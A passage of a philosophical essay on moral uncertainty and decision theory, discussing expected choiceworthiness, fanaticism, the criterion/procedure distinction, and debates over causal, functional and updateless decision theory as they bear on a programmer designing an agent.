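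An uncertain agent also has a reason to look for arguments. *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* defends the intuition that the right response to moral uncertainty is sometimes to think more before acting. If our agent could find out for certain which view is correct, it would have a 60 percent chance of breaking the promise for 10 points and a 40 percent chance of keeping it for 5. That averages 8 points, compared with 2 for deciding now, so finding out is worth up to 6 points of delay or trouble. Real reflection seldom brings certainty, so it is worth less. The agent with fixed weights would accept no delay or trouble to find out, because no answer would change its choice.

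Brian Weatherson thinks that acting on moral uncertainty involves the fetishism Smith described. His example is Martha, who thinks that eating meat is probably permissible but might be seriously wrong. If she orders vegetables to be safe, he argues, she must care about morality as such, because she doesn't value the cow's interests. *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* replies that the cow's interests may move Martha to the extent that she thinks they might matter. On that account she has no de dicto desire, but she still has a belief about what matters morally, and a good argument about animals could change what she orders.

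### Views that don't share a scale

The calculation counts a point on view 2 the same as a point on view 1, though possibly nothing in either view justifies this. If we divide all of view 2's scores by ten, the order of the two acts on that view and the ratio of their scores stay the same. But at the original probabilities, breaking the promise now scores 6 − 0.8 = 5.2 and keeping it scores 0.2, so the agent breaks it. At those probabilities, the agent breaks the promise whenever a point on view 2 counts for less than 0.6 of a point on view 1.

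*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) treats such cases separately. For views that have scales but no common unit, it discusses variance voting, which rescales each view's scores so that they are equally spread out on every view. With only two acts, the gap between them becomes the same size on both views, so the more probable view wins and the agent breaks its promise even at 0.6.

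A common scale has its own problem, known as fanaticism. Suppose the agent gives a probability of only 0.001 to a third view, on which breaking the promise scores −20,000. This lowers act A's expected score by 20 points, more than enough to make the agent keep its promise even after hearing the argument for view 1.

*There is no such thing as expected moral choice-worthiness* (2023) argues more generally that, on minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and any theory of how to choose under moral uncertainty must have pathological results.

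These are objections to the rule as advice. A programmer can still implement the rule if she puts some exchange rate between the views into the code. An observer needs to know that rate to predict what the program will do, and she can't infer it from being told that the program is trying to do what is right.

### Would any other name do?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the word "right" explains anything. The agent stores a probability for each moral view, revises it on hearing arguments and picks the act with the highest expected score. The prediction comes from these mechanical steps. If a programmer renames the variable "rightness" to "G17", the agent will still keep its promise at 0.6 and break it at 0.9. Hempel's distinction between a norm and a disposition to follow it also favours the sceptic, since it is the agent's disposition to follow its estimate of rightness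 that produces the act.

The sceptic is correct about renaming. But an observer who has never seen the code calls the variable "right" because of the role it plays, which includes what counts as evidence. Suppose the agent is told that view 2 has a consequence it can't accept, told that its owner would like it to break the promise, and offered $1,000 to raise view 1 to 90 percent. If only the unacceptable consequence changes its estimate, "right" is a good name for what it is estimating. If the owner's wishes are enough to change it, "what the owner wants" would be a better name, and if the money is enough, "what pays" would be. All of these agents could use the same formula, and their programmers could have called the variable "rightness" in each.

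The other part of the role is how the variable affects choice. Philosophers discuss the amoralist, who sincerely judges that acts are right but has no motivation to do them. Externalists think such a person is possible. Smith thinks she is either irrational or not really making moral judgements, because he takes a link with motivation to be part of what makes a judgement moral. But both sides can agree that she isn't trying to do what is right. An observer could track every change in her moral opinions without learning anything about what she will do next.

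The sceptic may answer that a role is only a mechanism described in less detail. That seems correct, so the word "right" tells someone who has read the code nothing new, but a person who hasn't can still learn a lot from it because she already knows how people argue about right and wrong. She can expect the agent to take counterexamples seriously, ignore bribes and perhaps put off an important decision until it has thought more.

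She can't expect it to agree with her about which acts are right. Arpaly notes that Kant thought it wrong to sell one's hair and held that women should obey their husbands, yet we still think he was writing about morality. Arpaly compares this with gravity, which Newton and Einstein both studied though their beliefs about it were very different. The comparison is disputable, because gravity acted on both men's instruments and it is controversial whether moral facts act on anyone. But people do seem able to mean the same thing by "right" while applying it to very different acts. As Arpaly says, a slave owner and an abolitionist could argue about slavery without talking past each other.

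An abolitionist and a slave owner might both sincerely be trying to do what is right. Someone who knew only that could not predict which of them would hand over a person who had escaped slavery. She could predict that the slave owner would be less likely to do it if the abolitionist persuaded him that it was wrong. Even that prediction might fail because, as Arpaly notes, many people who think they should go to the gym hardly ever go.

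## A builder who must choose a decision procedure

Suppose a client asks a programmer for an agent that will do the right thing when it meets Omega. The programmer could write an agent that pays the $100, since such agents earn more on average, or one that refuses, since paying after tails gains the agent nothing. McAllister called paying right for his agent, but he wasn't telling builders which program to write. Decision theorists argue about which act is rational, but their answer may not settle what she should build, because a theory of which acts are rational isn't yet a method for choosing them.

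### A standard and a method

Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is a claim about what makes an act right or rational, from a decision procedure, which is the method an agent actually follows. The philosopher William MacAskill illustrates the difference with chess in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). The standard for winning is checkmate, but a player who thinks about nothing else will play badly. She does better with rules such as keeping her queen back early on and valuing a rook above a bishop.

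In ethics as well, the criterion for a right act can differ from the best procedure for deciding how to act. By the utilitarian criterion, the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but someone might meet that criterion best by almost never lying and being kind to her friends. MacAskill adds that learning utilitarianism is true could make some people worse by its own standard, for instance if others began to feel used by them.

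Causal decision theory (CDT) can be a criterion or a procedure. The criterion, R_CDT, is that an act is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value. The procedure, P_CDT, outputs only acts that are rational according to R_CDT. Philosophers who defend CDT usually mean R_CDT, while people on LessWrong who complain that CDT loses money usually mean P_CDT.

Decision theorists disagree most often about Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take only a closed box or also take an open box containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, agents that take one box average $990,000 and agents that take both average $11,000. R_CDT counts taking both as the rational act, because the agent's choice can't change what is in the closed box and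 the open box adds $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theory favours taking only the closed box, because that choice is good evidence that it contains the million.

Suppose a builder accepts R_CDT and writes her program before the predictor examines it, so her choice of program will cause the prediction. She can expect $11,000 if she writes P_CDT and $990,000 if she writes a program that takes one box. Under R_CDT, then, she should not write P_CDT. The one-box program will later leave $1,000 behind, which is irrational according to R_CDT, but the builder can accept this and still think she wrote the right program.

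Under a rival criterion, R_UDT, an act is rational only if it would have been chosen by the procedure that produces the most expected value when followed consistently over an agent's lifetime.

| Criterion | Program to write before the prediction | Is taking one box rational once the machine is in the room? |
|---|---|---|
| R_CDT | One that takes one box | No |
| R_UDT | One that takes one box | Yes |

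Two builders who disagree about rationality could therefore write the same code, but whether they do depends on when the predictor fills the box. If the predictor filled it last week, after studying the builder's earlier work, nothing she writes today can affect its contents, and by R_CDT she should write a program that takes both boxes. By R_UDT she should probably still write a program that takes only that box, because builders who consistently do so usually find the million in it.

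Copies raise the same difficulty. A builder who wants two identical machines to do well in a prisoner's dilemma against each other can make both cooperate, and R_CDT supports this. But suppose one of the machines already runs P_CDT, cares only about its own payoff and can rewrite itself. If it expects to be copied tomorrow, it will rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. It has no reason to do this if the copy already exists, because the change won't affect the copy. People on LessWrong call the procedure a P_CDT agent would adopt "Son of CDT". Critics find it odd that such an agent should treat two equally similar copies differently because of when each was made.

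### The case for judging by success

Some defenders of UDT argue that a builder and a philosopher are asking the same question. They compare decisions with arithmetic. A person and a calculator may multiply 7 by 8 in different ways, but 56 is the correct answer for both. Likewise, they argue, whether a decision is good doesn't depend on whether a brain or a machine makes it. They conclude that if a sensible builder would make a machine take one box, a person in the same position should take one box too.

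This belongs to an approach called success-first decision theory, which judges a theory by how well the agents who follow it do. David Gauthier took this approach in *Morals by Agreement*, and McClennen's defence of resolute choice has a similar aim. We can set out the argument against R_CDT in steps:

1. Agents that run P_CDT earn less over their lifetimes than agents that run certain other procedures.
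2. Agents should run whichever procedure earns the most.
3. So agents should not run P_CDT.
4. If agents should not run the procedure that matches a criterion, the criterion is false.
5. So R_CDT is false.

Someone who accepts R_CDT can agree with everything through step 3 but reject step 4. Philosophers call a criterion self-effacing if it advises people not to reason by it. Many think utilitarianism is self-effacing, but few think this refutes it.

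Defenders of R_CDT have their own principle, that an act can't be rational if it will definitely make things worse. R_UDT violates this principle when the boxes are transparent. An agent that sees the million and still leaves the $1,000 is certainly $1,000 poorer than it could have been, even though agents disposed to do this usually do better. No criterion can satisfy both this principle and step 4, so each side gives up the one it finds less compelling. A third response is that no criterion has every property we want, just as Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can meet a certain list of reasonable conditions.

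The builder can leave this dispute open if she only wants a program for Newcomb's problem. Both sides accept step 3, which is the only step that affects her code.

### What remains when the results are known

Suppose the builder knew how every algorithm would perform, including each possible payoff and its probability. People disagree about whether the builder would still have anything to learn about which algorithm was rational.

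The suggestion that a rational choice is just a choice that wins leaves unclear whether to buy a $1 lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of paying $1,000,000,001. Buying it maximises expected money, because the expected payoff is slightly more than a dollar, but the buyer will almost certainly lose. If we redefine "rational" as "maximises expected winnings", the claim that it is rational to maximise expected winnings becomes empty. Someone who wonders whether to buy the ticket seems to be asking a real question, and the definition doesn't answer it.

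The axioms behind expected utility don't settle the question either. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its money also satisfies them. If it has only one dollar, it won't buy the ticket, because keeping the dollar scores 1 and buying the ticket scores about 0.00003.

Some philosophers conclude that "rational" expresses a basic idea that nobody can define in other terms. Derek Parfit held this view about reasons. He thought we could describe a reason as a fact that counts in favour of something, but that "counts in favour of" only means "gives a reason for". Sceptics reply by imagining a robot that forms hypotheses and pursues goals. It might have a word for how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis, or how strongly a hypothesis supports an act given its goals. The robot would use that word much as we use "reason", and there would be nothing mysterious about it. Philosophers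 on Parfit's side answer that they mean something else by "reason". They may be asking about something that doesn't exist, but their question is still different from the question of which algorithm earns the most.

In the lottery case, the builder knows exactly what the buying program and the keeping program will do, but she still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. There may be a fact about what she ought to prefer, or there may be only her preferences. Either way, she has to put some attitude to risk into the code, and an instruction to "build something rational" doesn't specify one.

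### MacAskill and Schwarz on functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, or FDT, as an improvement on both CDT and evidential decision theory. An FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision function gave a different output. If a predictor has simulated the agent, the simulation's output would be different too, so the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Their main argument for the theory was that FDT agents get more utility.

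MacAskill tests FDT with a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but the agent can see that it contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because it predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. Under FDT, the agent should take the left-hand box, because if the agent's decision function gave that output, the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb there. MacAskill thinks that under any plausible theory, an agent who is certain of the payoffs should choose the highest one, and FDT fails this requirement.

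MacAskill also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mix up the two kinds of question. They mostly compare how much utility agents get over their lives by following each theory, which is a way of comparing procedures. CDT and evidential decision theory are criteria for judging acts, so in his view FDT "is not playing the same game".

MacAskill doubts that FDT would win even if the theories were compared as decision procedures, because the best procedure depends on what the world is like and on the available computing power. In a world where people burn FDT agents at the stake, any other procedure is better. He says he is glad that he runs none of the three theories, since his brain couldn't do the calculations, and that he nearly always relies on rough rules. He expects a good answer to "what should we code into an AI?" to be much messier than any of the theories.

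His alternative is Global CDT, which uses expected utility to assess acts, characters, rules and anything else separately. Under Global CDT, betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for example because other people can tell who cooperates. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* objects that Global CDT fails in the counterfactual mugging if the agent never anticipated the game. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, it gives no weight to the $10,000 it could have won on heads, even when it assesses its own dispositions. The objection is weaker against a builder who writes the program before the toss, because the heads prize still affects her expected utility.

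Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that whether FDT agents do better depends on how we measure success. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. If we compare only agents who already face this choice, the ones who pay do far better. If we also count how often each kind of agent gets blackmailed, FDT agents may do better, because blackmailers usually leave alone agents they know won't pay.

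Schwarz accepts that an engineer might reasonably care about the second measure, but he would instead build a CDT agent that cares about what happens to others. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones each get 1 year in prison if both stay silent and 5 years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. The table shows the total sentence, which is what matters to a clone who cares about both equally.

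| | Other clone stays silent | Other clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| She confesses | 10 years | 10 years |

Staying silent is never worse for her and is sometimes much better, so even P_CDT can choose it. Similarly, an agent that would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer has an ordinary reason not to pay. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours.

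A reader replied that Schwarz was counting situations that FDT agents would rarely or never face, since a reliable blackmailer wouldn't threaten them. Schwarz answered that his predictors could make mistakes, so the situations were possible. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thought a somewhat better test was to compare agents' results in many different problems, regardless of how they got into them, though he admitted that he couldn't prove this.

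### A decision problem as a program

In reply to MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski, one of the two contributors to the LessWrong definition of UDT, said that how an agent comes to be in a decision problem should matter. He thinks every decision problem should come with a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction. The construction supplies the prior, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility under that prior.

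In Bomb, an agent whose policy is to take the left-hand box dies once in a trillion trillion runs and otherwise pays nothing, while one whose policy is to take the right-hand box always pays $100. Under the prior, taking the left-hand box is the better policy unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶. Demski compares an agent that ends up facing the bomb to a gambler who complains about losing a bet that was overwhelmingly likely to pay off.

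Another comment on the critique points out that MacAskill didn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If it sees a bomb, the calculation above applies. If it sees an empty left-hand box, an agent can adopt the policy of taking the left-hand box when that box is empty and the right-hand box when the left one contains a bomb. The predictor will then almost always leave the left-hand box empty, and in the rare case that it errs, the agent pays $100 and lives. UDT recommends this policy, so a builder couldn't write the best program for Bomb until she knew which version she faced.

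MacAskill also objected to using the prior at all. Suppose someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and finds she prefers hummus. He thought maximising expected utility by the prior would mean choosing avocado. Demski answered that the best policy by the prior is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer. As in the umbrella example, an updateless agent can respond to what it observes.

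People disagree partly because they want decision theory to do different things. On the advice stance, it is meant to help someone already in a situation choose what to do. On the design stance, it is meant for comparing procedures that someone might build. On the naturalist stance, it is meant to explain agents as a phenomenon in the world. The advice stance makes it natural to describe a problem by the agent's present beliefs and available acts. We can call this description a decision-point, but a designer needs to know more than it contains.

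For her, a decision problem is a function that takes in a decision procedure and returns a history of what happened, together with a utility. The function can call the procedure at several decision-points, but it can't read the procedure's code. For example, a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has these steps:

1. Tell the procedure that both boxes are full, and record what it would take.
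2. Put $1,000 in the small box. Put $1,000,000 in the large box only if the procedure would have left the small one.
3. Show the procedure the actual boxes and let it choose.

P_CDT takes both boxes in step 1, so the large box is empty and it gets $1,000. An updateless procedure leaves the small box in step 1 and gets $1,000,000. The function can't read code, so it could burn FDT agents at the stake only by identifying them through their choices. This excludes MacAskill's example by definition, but real people can read code, and a builder who expects this can't rely on the definition.

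Some familiar problems are defective when we try to write them as functions. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, but smoking doesn't cause cancer. Suppose half the population has the lesion, half smokes, and 80 percent of smokers have the lesion. P_CDT smokes if it enjoys smoking. But if we put P_CDT into everyone, everyone smokes, and only 50 percent of smokers have the lesion. The agent's information was false, so it would be unfair to blame the procedure for a bad result.

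We can exclude such cases by requiring observation calibration, which means that whenever the problem calls the procedure, the agent's probabilities must match the true ones, given its observation and that this procedure is running. The transparent boxes problem meets this requirement even though step 1 describes a full box that may never exist, because the agent's probabilities are correct for the runs in which the box really is full.

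David Lewis, who defended CDT, resisted a similar restriction. He thought decision theory should also apply to partly rational people who don't know themselves well. This is a reasonable demand on an adviser, but a designer has no reason to give her machine false beliefs. The machine could still acquire some, and calibration doesn't determine what it should do then.

A different fairness condition would require the agent's beliefs to be accurate on every call, including hypothetical ones. In step 1, the agent would have to think, "The boxes look full, but this may be only a test." Like the suspicious agent that pays Omega, an updating agent that cares about the real agent's money would then leave the small box whenever it thought the chance of a test was above about 0.1 percent. This condition favours updating procedures, while observation calibration favours updateless ones. Observation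 calibration seems to allow a wider range of problems, which is a reason to prefer it, but it isn't certain that it does.

### Are the two sides asking different questions?

MacAskill's Global CDT suggests that CDT and UDT can both be correct, because CDT judges acts and UDT judges policies. The design stance gives a reason to reject this view. If a problem is a function from procedures to results, and we judge procedures by their average results, the only question is which procedure has the best average. In any observation-calibrated problem, no procedure does better on average than the updateless one that uses the problem's own prior.

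A defender of R_CDT can accept this result and still deny that averages make an act rational. So the argument doesn't refute her criterion, but it does show which decision procedure a builder should choose if they have already decided to maximise average results.

The naturalist stance supplies another argument against the truce. What we call an agent is usually a collection of decisions that serve a common purpose. If each decision is rational on its own but they work against one another, we have left out something that made them the decisions of one agent. This doesn't require every agent to pay Omega. An agent might want utility only in the real world and be unsure which world that is. When such an agent learns how the coin landed, it is partly learning what to care about, so it can refuse to pay without abandoning its purpose. Nobody has yet worked this idea out in full.

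UDT also has a drawback for the builder, because it doesn't give her a single procedure that is best in every problem. For example, when the prize is $10,000, paying Omega is the best policy if the coin is fair but not if it lands heads only 0.5 percent of the time. After tails, an updating agent is in the same position in both problems, so no procedure that uses only the agent's present beliefs and options can give the best answer in both. The procedure must therefore include a prior, and the builder can't determine which one from the agent's present situation. CDT and evidential decision theory don't need this information, though CDT needs information about causes.

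### Why "winning" doesn't choose the prior

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that performance alone can't settle questions such as which prior a builder should pick. They consider four things that "winning" might mean.

One is avoiding strategies that are certain to do worse than some alternative. This rules out very little. The commuter who carries her umbrella only under a clear sky is following the worst of the four policies by her own prior, but no other policy does at least as well in every combination of sky and weather. Her policy would be the best one for someone who thought clear mornings usually turned wet. Clifton and DiGiovanni add that an agent can avoid sure losses without using precise probabilities.

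Winning might instead mean getting close to the best possible results in the long run. Many learning methods can do this if they can try different strategies enough times and see what happens. That is little help to an agent whose first mistake could be permanent, or to one that has only one chance, like Nesov's agent, which meets Omega once.

A third meaning is having worked well in the past, which is evidence about a new problem only if similar causes are at work in the past cases and the new one. People's gut feelings may be reliable for judging character and unreliable for picking shares, and we need some explanation of why before we can say where else to trust them. If we defend that explanation by pointing to its past success, we again have to ask whether that success will carry over to new problems.

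Finally, someone might favor a theory because it recommends acts that already seem sensible. But for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, an act's seeming sensible doesn't show that its consequences will be good. The dispute over Bomb also suggests that people's intuitions differ too much to be a basis for choosing between theories.

Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles we accept for reasons other than performance. Their examples include Occam's razor, which gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. With a few further principles, it could give a builder a prior. They don't think such principles will always settle the matter, and they favour suspending judgement in the cases left unsettled. A program still has to do something in those cases, even if it only waits or asks its owner.

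Demski's claim that UDT is optimal by its own prior doesn't help the builder choose, because it is equally true of the two agents that gave Omega opposite answers when their builders disagreed about No-mega.

### What the programmer has to ask her client

The programmer can now ask her client for the details that "do the right thing" left out. She needs a utility function, including whether the agent cares about anyone besides its owner and how it treats risk, and a prior, meaning the probabilities that the agent will meet Omega, No-mega or neither. She also needs to know which problems the agent will face, including whether others can predict its choices, copy it or read its code.

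She still needs a way to compute the answer. An updateless agent that scores every policy soon becomes impractical as sensors are added. With three yes-or-no sensors and two acts there are 256 policies, but with six sensors there are 64 possible observations and 2⁶⁴ policies, or about 18 billion billion. If nothing in the world responds to what the agent would have done after a different observation, she can use an updating algorithm instead. It will choose the same acts, as it did with the umbrella, and will need at most 128 scores to cover all 64 observations.

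A programmer who accepts R_UDT may therefore write an updating algorithm for a thermostat, while one who accepts R_CDT may write an updateless algorithm for an agent that will meet Omega.
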